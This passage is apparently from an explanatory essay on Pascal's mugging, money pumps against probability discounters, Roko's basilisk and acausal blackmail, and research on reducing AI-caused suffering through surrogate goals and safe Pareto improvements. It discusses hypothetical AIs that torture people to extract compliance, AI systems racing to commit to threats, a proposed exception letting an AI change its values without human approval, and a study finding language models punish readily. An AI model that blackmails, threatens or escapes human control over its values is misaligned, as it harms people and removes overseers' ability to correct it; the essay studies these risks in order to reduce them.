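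The penalty is much less of an obstacle for claims about the visible universe. Yudkowsky very loosely estimates that it could support 10^80 centuries of life, and that the prior chance of being among the hundred billion humans on whom all of this depends is about 10^-68. Overcoming that prior takes only about 226 bits of evidence. Anyone who watches 226 coin tosses comes to believe in a particular sequence that was just as improbable beforehand. A leverage penalty is therefore no reason to dismiss an s-risk supported by ordinary evidence.

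The penalty also leaves a gap that a threatener could use. *Tactics against antipascal mugging* points out that it works only if the threat involves a vast number of people, so it doesn't apply to a threat to make one person suffer with unimaginable intensity.

Hiller and Hasan give a simpler reason to doubt the mugger. They argue that a being with nearly unlimited powers would hardly bother to ask for a wallet, so the request is itself evidence against the powers. This is a good point, but it lowers the probability only by some fixed factor. If the factor is 1,000, the mugger can make up for it by promising 1,000 times as much.

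Kaczmarek, in *Waging War on Pascal's Mugger*, proposes that we may ignore outlandish possibilities, whatever their size. An outcome is outlandish if it could happen only on theories that we barely believe. Kaczmarek compares the usual mugger with a warlord who, in return for some pocket change, will release medicine for millions of children if it snows in Los Angeles at dawn a week from now. Both offers are very unlikely to save anyone, but snow in Los Angeles fits our understanding of the world, unlike the mugger's interdimensional magic.

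This prevents the mugger from compensating for an implausible story by naming a bigger number. It also lets the agent learn, since seeing a gap in the sky could make the strange theories credible enough to count. But as Kaczmarek acknowledges, it doesn't protect the agent from ordinary lies. For example, the warlord might take the money and throw the medicine into the sea.

### Other possible muggers

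Hiller and Hasan's own solution resembles the argument that rival gods cancel out in Pascal's wager. Someone else in the alley might give Pascal just as many days of bliss for refusing to pay. Pascal hadn't thought of this person because only the mugger had spoken, but he has no reason to think the second story less likely than the first. If every fantastic result of paying is matched by an equally likely and equally large result of refusing, he can ignore them all and decide based on what the wallet is worth.

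The two sides have to balance exactly, since even a tiny difference in probability is decisive when the stakes are this large. A commenter on Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Mugging* argues that we should expect some difference because people keep their word more often than chance would predict.

Hiller and Hasan reply that the real probabilities may well differ, but that Pascal, given his evidence, has no reason to favour either side. That is plausible when his only evidence is a stranger's word, but not once the stranger has opened the sky, unless a rival has given an equally impressive display. Hiller and Hasan accept that if the two sides don't balance, perhaps Pascal should take the offer.

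Their reply does not undermine ordinary precautions. A driver's emissions are slightly more likely to do harm than good, so no equal chance of benefit cancels the risk, however small it is. Likewise, if we have reason to think a project makes astronomical suffering less likely, the bare possibility that it does the opposite doesn't cancel its expected benefit. The project's supporters need evidence about the direction of its effect as well as its possible size.

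### A policy of refusal

Another commenter on Yudkowsky's post objects that if one unlikely threat can dominate a decision, then "anyone can yank my chain" by mentioning big enough numbers. Once people learn that this works, the threats will never stop, so it may be better to refuse them all.

Ordinary extortion shows how such a policy works. Suppose a kidnapping costs a gang $20,000 and the ransom is $100,000. Kidnapping a company's staff is then profitable only if the company pays more than one time in five. A gang has no reason to kidnap the staff of a company that is known never to pay, but the employees will still suffer if a gang doesn't know about the policy or doesn't believe it.

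The policy therefore works only if the threatener wants the money and can find out how the victim behaves. It does not deter a sadist who would hurt people anyway. Threats between agents who never communicate raise separate problems, because neither can observe what the other does.

Even when these conditions hold, an agent with unbounded disvalue can't justify refusing to pay on the grounds that it saves money. Suppose refusing deters every liar, but leaves a 10^-30 chance that a genuine threatener tortures 10^40 people. That is 10^10 expected victims, which outweighs any amount of money the agent could save. The agent could justify refusal if paying attracts more genuine threats. If an agent who never pays faces one genuine threat in its lifetime, and an agent who pays faces ten but can afford to meet only three, then paying leaves seven threats unmet instead of one. But this assumes that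 beings with real powers respond to the agent's reputation. If the nine extra threats all come from liars, and the agent pays three of the ten at random, it still has a 30 per cent chance of buying off the real one.

The agent must also keep to its policy when the mugger confronts it, even though paying then has the higher expected value. The better the evidence that this mugger is genuine, the harder it is to defend sacrificing his victims for the sake of a reputation.

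### Harm without a threat

A policy of refusing threats doesn't help when no one makes a threat. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a stranger in a pub tells Pascal's descendant that a secret organisation is about to release a plague that will wipe out humanity. According to the stranger, the brewery that makes Pascal's beer also develops vaccines, and it is £2 short on its electricity bill. If Pascal buys the stranger a pint, the brewery can finish the only vaccine in time.

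Pascal gives the plague a one in a billion chance of being real and, if it is, gives the rest of the story a one in a million chance, for a combined probability of 1 in 10^15. But the Earth may remain habitable for another billion years and support 10^16 future lives, so the pint saves ten lives in expectation. Pascal objects that humanity will almost certainly die out early for some other reason. Even if that lowers the value of the pint by a factor of 100, his £2 still saves a tenth of a life in expectation.

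The leverage penalty doesn't help Pascal here. On Yudkowsky's version of Hanson's reasoning, the chance of being one of the few people responsible for the fate of N others is at most about 100 in N. For 10^16 lives that is 1 in 10^14, and the probability Pascal assigns is already within that limit, at a tenth of it. The story also isn't outlandish in Kaczmarek's sense, since it involves only a disease, a vaccine and an unpaid bill.

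Pascal buys the pint, and the stranger warns him that every decision he makes from now on will be like this one. If he drives to one shop, he might pass a diplomatic building and crash into an envoy who is about to prevent a nuclear war. Pascal answers that the same shop has calming blue packaging, which might save some future leader from a rash decision. The stranger congratulates him on an equally absurd story but denies that the two have exactly the same probability. Any difference, however small, will outweigh Pascal's reasons for preferring one shop to the other. The stranger adds that Pascal "might even have to commit murder".

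Hiller and Hasan answer that at least some of these risks balance. They concede that their argument works against Balfour's only when the risks balance. In the case of the shops they seem to, because neither story comes with any evidence. A real vaccine company with a funding gap would be different.

A case from Monton makes the moral problem plainer. An agent who maximises expected utility tortures one child to prevent suffering far away. Suppose, for example, that the torture lasts a year and has a 1 in 10^30 chance of sparing distant beings 10^31 years of similar suffering. In expectation, the torture prevents ten years of suffering and causes one, so the agent tortures the child, almost certainly without preventing any suffering.

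Someone who thinks torture is wrong whatever its results can refuse to torture the child. To refuse, someone who counts only suffering has to argue that the probability is too small to matter, that the distant suffering counts for less than its size suggests, or that torturing the child is just as likely to make things worse. The last argument depends on evidence. Someone who ignores tiny probabilities doesn't need that evidence, because 1 in 10^30 is far below every threshold anyone has proposed.

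### A money pump for discounters

Philosophers test decision rules with money pumps, which are series of trades that an agent makes willingly but that are certain to leave it worse off. According to Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments*, a money-pump argument must show that an otherwise rational agent would pay for something it could have kept for free, even though it knew in advance which choices it would face.

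*Probability discounting and money pumps* (Kosonen, 2024) shows that people who ignore small probabilities can be exploited because they violate the Independence axiom. If X is better than Y, Independence requires a chance of X to be better than the same chance of Y, as long as the agent gets the same thing otherwise. Discounters violate this because adding a stage to a lottery can make one prize's probability small enough for them to ignore while the other's stays above the threshold.

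Take an agent with Buffon's threshold of 1 in 10,000 who holds a ticket with a 1 in 2,000 chance of winning $1,000. A bookmaker tells the agent two things:

- If the ticket wins, the agent may swap the $1,000 for a 1 in 10 chance of $1 million.
- For 10 cents, the agent may cancel the swap now and simply keep the ticket.

The agent knows it would accept the swap, because a 1 in 10 chance is well above the threshold and makes the gamble worth $100,000. But at the start, a ticket with the swap offers a 1 in 20,000 chance of $1 million, which the agent ignores.

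| Plan | Prospect | Value to the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the ticket and swap if it wins | 1 in 20,000 chance of $1 million | 0 |
| Keep the ticket and refuse the swap | 1 in 2,000 chance of $1,000 | 50 cents |
| Pay to cancel the swap | 1 in 2,000 chance of $1,000, minus 10 cents | 40 cents |

So the agent pays the 10 cents for a ticket it could have had for nothing by turning down the swap later. An agent who maximises expected value wouldn't pay, since the ticket with the swap is worth $50. Tail discounting doesn't help, because it also ignores the 1 in 20,000 chance of $1 million and still gives the plain ticket some value.

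If the agent doesn't think ahead, it keeps the ticket for free, but Kosonen shows that a bookmaker can take its money by running the trades in reverse. The agent starts with the 1 in 20,000 chance of $1 million, which it considers worthless, and pays 10 cents to swap it for a 1 in 2,000 chance of $1,000. If that wins, it swaps the $1,000 for a 1 in 10 chance of $1 million. Together, the two trades give it the same 1 in 20,000 chance of $1 million it started with, minus 10 cents.

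The agent could instead adopt a rule against paying for any plan that it could follow more cheaply. The rule forbids the 10-cent payment in the first example. But if the bookmaker's version of the ticket has a very slightly lower chance of winning, the two plans are no longer the same, so the rule doesn't apply and the agent pays for something worse than it already had.

A bookmaker can also make money from the threshold. Suppose a discounter ignores probabilities below 1 in 10,000. It values a ticket with exactly that chance of winning $1 million at $100. If there is a one-in-a-million possibility that the ticket is void, the chance of winning falls just below the threshold, and the agent treats the ticket as worthless. The agent would pay almost $100 to remove a flaw that lowers the ticket's expected value by a hundredth of a cent. Kosonen finds this less worrying than the other money pump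 because the agent at least gets a slightly better ticket.

### Sticking to a plan

A resolute agent makes a plan at the start and follows it unless something unexpected happens. In the ticket example, it plans to refuse the swap, so it has no reason to pay the 10 cents. If it wins, it has to turn down a 1 in 10 chance of $1 million and keep the $1,000, which many people would do anyway.

Kosonen argues that resoluteness becomes intolerable when the stakes are harms. Suppose a machine nearly always pays out $100, but has a 1 in 5,000 chance of stopping to offer a choice. The agent can leave with nothing, or press a button that has a 49 per cent chance of causing 10^20 years of suffering and otherwise pays $100.

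Any discounter who reaches the button will leave without pressing it. But at the start, a plan to press it has only about a 1 in 10,200 chance of leading to the suffering, which is just below Buffon's threshold, so the discounter ignores that chance and treats the plan as a guaranteed $100. A plan to leave has a 1 in 5,000 chance of yielding nothing, which is above the threshold, so the discounter values it at $99.98 and prefers the plan to press.

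An agent that isn't resolute foresees that it will leave, so it pays a cent for a machine that presses the button automatically. A resolute agent saves the cent but has to press the button itself, accepting a 49 per cent chance of hell for $100 when it could walk away. Kosonen thinks no reasonable theory recommends this. The choice would be just as bad if nobody were trying to exploit the agent, because a discounter who could lock in the decision at the start would do so.

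That is a stronger objection to discounting than the loss of a few cents, but it doesn't show that we should weigh every probability without limit. Kosonen notes that agents with unbounded utilities are also open to money pumps, because they violate versions of Independence that apply to infinitely many prospects at once.

### Who can exploit whom

The ways of exploiting these agents demand very different things of the exploiter:

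| Agent | Who can exploit it | What the exploiter needs |
|---|---|---|
| Maximises expected value, with no limit on disvalue | Anyone who can talk to it | A large enough number |
| Maximises expected utility, with a limit on disvalue | A threatener it finds fairly credible, or one who keeps coming back | Evidence or patience |
| Ignores small probabilities, with no limit on disvalue | A threatener whose story is above the threshold, or a bookmaker | Evidence, or knowledge of the threshold and control of a lottery |

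The first row assumes that the agent has no credibility penalty and doesn't think rival stories cancel out. Resoluteness protects a discounter from the bookmaker in the ticket example, but not from a credible threatener. Once a threat's probability is above the threshold, the threatener can name as many victims as he likes, provided that the larger number doesn't push the probability back below it.

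The mugger is more dangerous than the bookmaker because he needs only words. The bookmaker has to learn the threshold below which the agent ignores probabilities, and convince the agent that the odds are exactly what he says they are. But such an agent may face a risk split into stages even without a bookmaker, as in the example of the machine with the button.

Real institutions seldom meet either character. Lewis's *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* describes the one-in-a-million risks that airlines and civil engineers guard against. These risks come from known ways that engines and buildings fail, and nobody can raise the stakes mid-conversation. Institutions do face ransom demands, but those usually involve a credible threat to a limited number of people, so an ordinary policy of refusal can work.

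A sincere appeal like the one in Balfour's pub is the closest thing to a mugging. A foundation may hear from many applicants who each describe a small chance of protecting an enormous future. If it ranks them by expected value alone, it rewards whoever assumes the largest population. It can reduce this problem by making every applicant use the same estimate of the future's size, so that they compete on evidence of how much their projects would change the probability of protecting it.

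Regulators are more likely to face the discounter's problem. Suppose a safety agency ignores any chance of disaster below 1 in 10,000, and a company applies to build a plant with a 1 in 5,000 chance of developing a fault that leads to disaster 49 per cent of the time. The agency approves the plant because the overall chance of disaster is below its threshold. If the fault then appears, the agency will want to shut the plant down, so it should make sure it will have the power to do that before it approves the plant.

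## Acausal blackmail and Roko's basilisk

An acausal threat is a supposed threat from an agent that has no contact with its target, perhaps because the agent doesn't exist yet. It works only through each side's reasoning about the other. In the best-known example, Roko's basilisk, a future AI tortures people who knew it might exist but did not help create it.

### Influence without contact

The idea grew out of a puzzle about copies. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, imagine two identical agents who can't communicate and must each cooperate or defect. Each agent's payoff depends on both choices:

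| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2 | 0 |
| Defect | 3 | 1 |

Neither choice affects the other. But the agents reason identically, so they will do the same thing, and each gets 2 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. Decision theories disagree about what an agent should do here:

- Causal decision theory ranks acts by what they cause. Defecting pays 1 more whatever the other agent does, so the agent defects.
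- Evidential decision theory ranks acts by what the agent should expect if it performs them. Cooperating is evidence that the copy cooperates too, so the agent cooperates.
- Functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, propose, asks which output of the agent's decision procedure would have the best results. The copy runs the same procedure, so the agent cooperates.
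- Updateless decision theory, which the cryptographer Wei Dai developed, chooses the best policy for every possible observation in advance and then follows it. It also takes into account that copies choose alike, so the agent cooperates.

An updateless agent can keep to a plan that looks bad once it knows more. According to *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023), an agent that wants to act as it would ideally have committed to act must choose a rule instead of a single act and stop conditioning on what it has observed.

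The other agent needn't be an exact copy. If it makes the same choice 90 per cent of the time, cooperating is worth 1.8 on average and defecting 1.2. With these payoffs, cooperating is better when the two choices match more than 75 per cent of the time.

Extortion can also exploit a correlation without causation. In another of Soares and Fallenstein's examples, an AI that trades shares estimates a 0.4 per cent chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher who can predict the AI perfectly finds out whether there is a scandal. The researcher then asks for $100 million only if there is no scandal and the AI will pay, or if there is a scandal and the AI will refuse.

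An evidential agent pays because paying is evidence that there is no scandal, even though paying does nothing to prevent one. Over all cases, it loses an average of $100.2 million, while causal and functional agents, which both refuse, lose an average of $0.6 million.

### The 2010 post

In July 2010, a user called Roko published the argument on LessWrong, a community blog that Yudkowsky founded. Roko suggested that a superintelligent AI might have committed itself to punishing people who had known about existential risks but had not given all their disposable income to reducing them. Fear of this punishment would increase donations and humanity's chance of surviving to create the AI. Roko was thinking of an AI that followed "coherent extrapolated volition", Yudkowsky's term for a way of pursuing human goals that leaves room for moral progress.

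Roko offered this as a reason not to build such an AI. In *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko’s basilisk*, Rob Bensinger (2015) quotes an exchange in which a commenter objected that threats of torture would bring Yudkowsky's research institute a mob with pitchforks rather than more money, and Roko replied that he was on the side of the mob.

Roko also reported that the idea had given someone at the institute terrible nightmares. Yudkowsky called him an idiot, deleted the post and its comments, and banned the topic. Alignment Forum's *Roko's basilisk* reproduces Yudkowsky's comment, which gives two reasons for the ban. He wanted to prevent more nightmares, and he didn't want to give distant superintelligences a motive to blackmail people who thought about them in enough detail. He doubted that anyone foolish enough to try thinking about them that way knew the necessary detail.

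In 2014, Yudkowsky wrote on Reddit that he had never thought Roko's scenario might be right. He said he had feared that some variant of it might work, and saw no benefit in spreading it. His 2010 comment sounds more alarmed, but even there he said the obvious solution was to ignore all such blackmail.

Other users generally rejected Roko's argument, but the ban made it hard for them to explain why. Outside websites assumed that the community believed in the basilisk, and some described the argument as an appeal for donations. Bensinger knew of no cited example of anyone using it to ask for money. LessWrong had lifted the ban by the time he wrote, but the community's reputation for believing in the basilisk has lasted. Defector's *What If We Could Have A Future?* (2026) still calls the basilisk popular among "hyper-rationalists, futurists, effective altruists".

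### What the threat requires

To turn the story into a reason to obey, one needs at least five premises:

1. An AI of this kind will exist.
2. It can model people who are now dead or far away well enough to know how they would respond.
3. It gains something by punishing them afterwards.
4. They comply because they foresaw the punishment.
5. No other agent threatens the opposite.

Roko's AI is supposed to be benevolent and yet torture people for giving too little. Yudkowsky objected that torture and blackmail go against common human values, so an AI that shared those values wouldn't use them. Roko thought the punishment would be unjust but "oh-so-very utilitarian". An AI that cared only about total welfare might torture a few people to save many more, and a hostile AI would have no scruples. So an AI willing to torture people is possible, but it would still need a reason to carry out the punishment.

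Each party has to be able to model the other. The Alignment Forum illustrates this with Alice, who lives now, and Bob, who will live later. Alice knows Bob's source code, so she can work out that he will do things she likes if she leaves him a large sum of money, and things she dislikes if she doesn't. Bob's threat can therefore influence her before he exists.

People know nothing comparable about any future AI. Yudkowsky wrote in 2014 that nobody on Earth, including himself, knew enough to set themselves up for this kind of blackmail, even on purpose. A person who imagines a vengeful superintelligence has made up a character whose behavior doesn't depend on what a real AI later decides.

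The AI would also have to reconstruct people who had died before it existed. It is debatable whether a simulation of a dead person would be that person, but its suffering would matter either way to someone who wants to reduce all suffering.

### What the AI would gain

By the time the AI exists, people have already donated or not, and torturing them can't change that. A causal agent would therefore see punishment as a waste of resources. An evidential agent that knew who had donated would agree, because punishing people would no longer be evidence of larger donations.

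An updateless agent could have a reason to punish, but only if its policy made a difference to what people did:

gain from punishing = (compliance if it punishes − compliance if it doesn't) × value of compliance − cost of punishing

Suppose a thousand people hear about the basilisk and ten are frightened enough to donate. They can't see the AI's policy, so the same ten would donate whether or not it was going to torture the other 990. Carrying out the torture would use resources without gaining any donations. Even an AI that benefited from people's fear would do better to let them believe in the punishment and then not carry it out.

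The victim, on the other hand, can give in without an unusual decision theory. Someone convinced that a future AI will punish non-donors can donate now to avoid the punishment, which is ordinary cause and effect. Causal decision theory removes the AI's motive to punish, but that won't reassure someone who thinks the AI will punish people anyway.

### A policy of ignoring threats

Yudkowsky and Soares use a blackmail example to show how a policy of refusal can work. A blackmailer has a program that will publish secrets, costing her and her victim $1 million each. Once it is running, only a payment of $1,000 from the victim can stop it. She starts it only if she predicts that the victim will pay.

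Causal and evidential agents pay once the program is running, because $1,000 is much less than $1 million. The blackmailer can predict this, so she starts the program. A functional agent refuses even if the program is already running. If the blackmailer always predicts correctly, she leaves this agent alone.

If she wrongly starts the program against 0.09 per cent of those who would refuse, refusing costs $900 on average, which is still less than the payment. Paying becomes the better choice once her error rate exceeds 0.1 per cent.

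The same reasoning applies to the basilisk. If an AI can predict who would give in to it, it can also predict who wouldn't, so people don't need to announce their policy. If it can't predict them, its decision to punish doesn't influence them.

Yudkowsky's solution is to accept acausal trades that benefit both sides and ignore all acausal blackmail. The rule is sensible, but nobody has proved that it always works. According to the Alignment Forum, there isn't yet a formal definition of a blackmail-free equilibrium, meaning a stable situation in which no agent has a reason to blackmail another.

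The rule has the same problem with enormous stakes as a policy of refusing ordinary muggers. Suppose the demand is 40 years of someone's work and the punishment is 10^20 years of suffering. If giving in were certain to prevent the punishment, a 1 in 10^18 chance of being punished for refusing would be reason enough to give in.

But giving in doesn't guarantee safety either. If r is the chance of punishment for someone who ignores threats and g is the chance for someone who gives in, a person who minimises expected suffering should give in only if

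(r − g) × 10^20 > 40

It isn't clear that refusing carries a higher probability of punishment than giving in. People who give in are more attractive targets for blackmail, and they may be punished anyway if they fail to meet some of the demands. A rival AI might also punish anyone who helped the first. For someone who puts no limit on how much suffering can count, therefore, neither deterrence nor the mere possibility of punishment settles whether to give in.

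### Races to commit first

A more serious objection is that an agent might make its threat before the other side has settled on refusing. In *The Commitment Races problem* (2019), Kokotajlo compares this to the game of Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel forces the other to swerve, but if both do it at once, they crash.

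Agents that care only about consequences have an incentive to commit early, before they have thought carefully. Even agents who never meet could be in a race to commit, because the race depends on the order in which they learn about each other's commitments, not on clock time.

A policy of resisting threats can make things worse. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that both commit to punishing bullies but use different rules for dividing things fairly. One system makes a request it considers reasonable, the other considers it bullying, and they go to war.

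Yudkowsky thinks commitment races happen only when agents reward a threatener for committing first. Suppose two people must divide $10, and one demands $6 and threatens to leave both with nothing if the other refuses. The other can accept with a probability slightly below 5/6, so that the demand brings in slightly less than $5 on average. The threatener would have done better by proposing an even split, however early they made the commitment. This response needs no counter-threat, but the responder must be able to stick to the rule and the threatener must understand it.

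It is still unclear whether there is a general solution. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a LessWrong post from April 2025, proposed that an agent could resist acausal influence by making its own commitment before simulating the other side. Within days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw and withdrew the claim that such resistance was easy.

People may find it particularly hard to stick to a policy. Kokotajlo once resolved to be updateless, but later wrote, "I am now glad that I couldn't actually commit to anything then." A frightened person may sincerely decide to ignore the basilisk and then lie awake worrying about it.

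But commitment races don't support Roko's argument, because they require each side to learn something about what the other has committed to. People can't inspect the policy of an AI that doesn't exist, so their failure to resist doesn't give it a reason to punish. Commitment races are a more realistic concern for future AI systems that can examine one another's code.

### A threat nobody has made

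The basilisk is an extreme case of Pascal's mugging because the victim has to come up with the threatener, the demand and the punishment. In Bostrom's story, Pascal at least hears a stranger claim to have magic powers.

Roko imagined an AI that punishes people for giving too little to reduce existential risk. We can just as easily imagine an AI that punishes people for giving anything, because they helped its rival. A third might punish people who obey imaginary threats, to discourage the practice. Each could threaten 10^20 years of suffering or 10^40, and we have no observations that show which is more likely. People would therefore feel compelled to do different things depending on which story they happened to hear.

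Someone who ignores small probabilities can ignore all these stories. A fanatic can't, and might reply, as with the many possible muggers, that the stories are very unlikely to balance exactly. But the fanatic can't tell which story is slightly more probable, so they have no more reason to obey Roko's AI than its opposite.

A person can therefore dismiss the basilisk without deciding whether fanaticism is true. Doing so doesn't commit them to dismissing every s-risk that involves threats.

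### Threats between real powers

States and armed groups threaten each other openly, and their threats meet most of the conditions that the basilisk fails to meet:

| | Roko's basilisk | A threat between two states |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence that the threatener exists | None | Its government and its weapons |
| How the target learns of the demand | By imagining it | From the threatener |
| What carrying out the threat achieves | Nothing, unless people can foresee the AI's policy | Credibility in later disputes |
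| Evidence about how likely it is | None | Past conflicts, and each side's aims and abilities |

A state that carries out a threat can't undo the defiance that provoked it, but it can frighten its next opponent. Punishment can therefore be worthwhile for an agent that considers only what its actions cause.

The two sides in a nuclear standoff can also bargain. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the American and Soviet leaders exchanged letters, watched each other's forces and made concessions. Nobody can negotiate with the basilisk or check whether it has changed its mind.

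We can estimate the probability of a real threat by breaking it into steps. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that two future powers capable of causing astronomical suffering will come into serious conflict. Suppose there is then a 5 per cent chance that one of them threatens to cause such suffering, and a 10 per cent chance that it carries out the threat. The probability that all three happen is 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.1, or 1 in 2,000.

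These figures are invented, but evidence could change each of them, whereas no comparable evidence could change an estimate for the basilisk. Historians can study how often rivals fight, how often they threaten civilians and how often they carry out those threats. Strategists can ask what each side would gain. If threats against civilians proved ten times rarer than assumed, the estimate would fall to 1 in 20,000.

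History may still be a poor guide to conflicts between advanced AI systems. Kokotajlo accepts that brutal threats and destructive fights are fairly rare among people today, but notes that they still happen, especially where no authority prevents them. An AI system might be able to commit itself to a threat by changing its code, whereas few people can bind themselves by force of will. It might also have less reason to fear retaliation. On the other hand, large-scale threats may remain as unlikely as Tobias Baumann expects. Both sides can point to facts about incentives and abilities, some of which developers may be able to change through how they design AI systems.

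## Preventing worst outcomes from AI without fanatical premises

Developers can influence some of the incentives and abilities that make threats between AI systems dangerous, and the case for trying needs neither tiny probabilities nor unlimited stakes. It has four premises:

1. Some s-risks from AI are improbable but not negligible.
2. People can influence some of their causes now.
3. The work is cheap, and very few people do it.
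4. Much of it also serves other goals, such as preventing war or human extinction.

If these claims are true, some people should do this work. This conclusion is modest because it doesn't put the work ahead of everything else.

### What fifty people might achieve

This illustrative estimate uses invented figures. Suppose the risk of astronomical suffering from AI is 1 in 1,000, which is compatible with what specialists have written. Suppose also that fifty people, roughly the size of the field today, lower that risk by 1 per cent over their careers. Together they reduce the probability by 1 in 100,000, so each person's share is 1 in 5 million. A voter in an election with 20 million voters has a similar chance of deciding the result.

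The table compares this with a risk of 1 in 10^15 that the same fifty people also lower by 1 per cent. In both cases the suffering would last 10^20 years. The last row uses the exponential value function with a limit on disvalue and K at 10^12 years, and assumes no other suffering.

| | Risk of 1 in 1,000 | Risk of 1 in 10^15 |
|---|---|---|
| Joint reduction | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10^17 |
| Each person's share | 1 in 5 million | 1 in 5 × 10^18 |
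| Expected suffering each person prevents | 2 × 10^13 years | 20 years |
| Equivalent certain suffering, with a limit on disvalue | 200,000 years | 6 seconds |

At 1 in 10^15, the first premise fails. The work could still require few resources and be useful for other goals, but a career is a lot to give up for six seconds. Advocates could restore the original expected value only by claiming that the suffering would last 10^32 years. The second premise would also be hard to defend, because nobody understands such a remote danger well enough to know how to make it 1 per cent less likely.

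If the probability is 1 in 1,000, many people who ignore small probabilities can still accept the argument, as long as they judge contributions together and set their threshold lower than Buffon's.

There is good evidence that the work is cheap and neglected. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that tries to reduce s-risks from AI, was seeking only $400,000 to meet its 2026 budget, according to its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025). It estimates that one of its two main research areas, on bargaining between AI systems, occupies the equivalent of about 2.5 full-time workers. It is less clear whether anyone can influence the causes of s-risks, and the answer depends on the specific measures.

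### Redirecting threats

A surrogate goal is an extra goal that someone gives an AI agent so that threats will target something harmless. Suppose a fraudulent company threatens to spend $100 on spreading rumours about a restaurant unless the owner's AI agent buys a listing in its directory. The owner could have designed the agent to care as much about stopping the company from burning $100 of its own money as about stopping the rumours. The company could then threaten to burn the money instead and have the same chance of getting its way. If the agent refuses and the company carries out this threat, the restaurant is unharmed. For an s-risk, the original threat would be to create suffering, and the surrogate threat would be to do something that would use as many of the threatener's resources but hurt nobody.

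Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, tested whether language models can behave this way. They prepared 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat, an equally costly threat to burn money, and a pointless threat, such as spending the money on pineapple pizzas. Ideally, a model would give in to the money-burning threat exactly as often as it had originally given in to the ordinary one, and its other behaviour would stay the same. The researchers compared four methods:

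- **Prompting:** they explained surrogate goals in the model's instructions.
- **Fine-tuning:** they trained the model further on examples of the responses they wanted.
- **Three steps:** one query detects a surrogate threat, a second translates it into the ordinary threat, and a third asks the model to respond to the translation. The model doesn't see the surrogate threat when it decides.
- **Three steps with a trained translator:** they also fine-tuned a model for the second step.

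Fine-tuning and the three-step methods matched the original responses about equally well, and far better than prompting. The three-step methods had the fewest side effects. In 1,216 other situations where money might burn but nobody made a threat, the three-step methods changed the models' choices by about 1 to 5 percentage points, while fine-tuning changed them by about 9.

These results show that the behaviour is possible, at least in simple cases. The models were old ones (GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3) and could only give in or refuse, whereas a real target might also call the police or retaliate. The experiments also didn't test whether threateners would switch to the harmless threat, which they have no reason to do if the agent cares equally about both. In *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, DiGiovanni suggests making the agent as responsive to a surrogate threat as to an ordinary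 one that would be slightly worse for the threatener to carry out. The threatener would then prefer the surrogate, provided it trusted the agent to respond as promised.

### Making conflict less destructive

Surrogate goals are one kind of safe Pareto improvement, a change to how agents bargain that makes all of them better off however they would otherwise have bargained. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, give an example based on the game of Chicken. The numbers are the payoffs to the first and second driver:

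| Choices | Original game | With a contract |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| First dares, second swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| First swerves, second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

Under the contract, the drivers write down "dare" or "swerve" instead of acting, and then do what the contract prescribes for that pair of answers. If both write "dare", they crash with probability 5/12 and otherwise both swerve, for an average payoff of −2. The other rows have better results because the contract uses an option that gives the first driver 8 points and the second none, and requires the first driver to share the points. The second driver would never choose this option alone.

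Every payoff moves halfway towards 5, so the drivers face the same strategic problem as before and should write down whatever they would have done. They don't need to agree on who would have won. In tests on randomly generated games, Sauerberg and Oesterheld found that allowing payments between players made such improvements considerably more common than earlier methods did.

AI systems might be able to sign contracts of this kind by showing each other their code. In one of DiGiovanni's examples, one AI demands half the control over a successor system, and another demands 80 per cent and will set off a doomsday device if refused. Each could keep its demand but agree that if bargaining fails, they will fight without the device and so avoid destroying everything.

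An agent that expects this safety net may demand more. DiGiovanni thinks others will accept the arrangement only if it doesn't encourage higher demands, and researchers have not settled how to define or guarantee this condition. Developers could also rule out the arrangement by accident. If they forbid an AI to change its values without human approval, it can't adopt a surrogate goal after a war has killed everyone who could approve. DiGiovanni would add an exception for that case, though any exception to human control needs care.

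DiGiovanni expects advanced AI systems to use safe Pareto improvements by default, which limits how much the research can achieve. The research is useful mainly when an early mistake would otherwise stop the systems from using these improvements.

### Failing without cruelty

An AI with the wrong goals might kill everyone, but one that wanted to cause suffering would cause far more of it. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Model Persona Research Agenda* therefore treats malice as a separate problem from other failures, and treats a misaligned AI that is cruel as worse than one that is indifferent to people.

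One way to limit the damage from AI failures is to choose goals that are harmless when reversed. If an AI's goal is to minimise suffering, a bug that reverses the goal produces an AI that maximises suffering. Developers could instead have the AI rank something trivial as the worst outcome, such as a particular number being written on a sheet of paper. The same bug would then make the AI try to write that number. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research* page notes that Yudkowsky independently arrived at an idea similar to surrogate goals while writing about how to keep AI designs far from outcomes worse than death. The approach is still a proposal, and it would protect against only some kinds of error.

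Developers can also avoid rewarding spite, an intrinsic motivation to frustrate what others want. Suppose an AI can give up 1 point to make its rival lose 5. Selecting AIs by their own scores discourages this, but selecting them by their margin over the rival rewards it, because the margin grows by 4. Training then favours AIs that hurt others. *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* (Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton) suggests using absolute scores, replacing some zero-sum games, in which one side's gain is the other's loss, and removing vengeful behaviour from the human examples that AIs imitate. By the end of 2025, the Center on Long-Term Risk had studied whether training on zero-sum games makes language models spiteful but had not published the results.

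Some language models already punish readily. In *Outraged AI*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2025) had language models and 1,017 people watch one player divide 30 points with another. The observer had 10 points and could give up as many as 9 of them to wipe out the first player's earnings. People punished more as the division became less fair, and less as punishing required more points. The models punished more often overall. Their punishment rate jumped as soon as the split went from 15:15 to 16:14, and the number of points required had less effect on their decisions.

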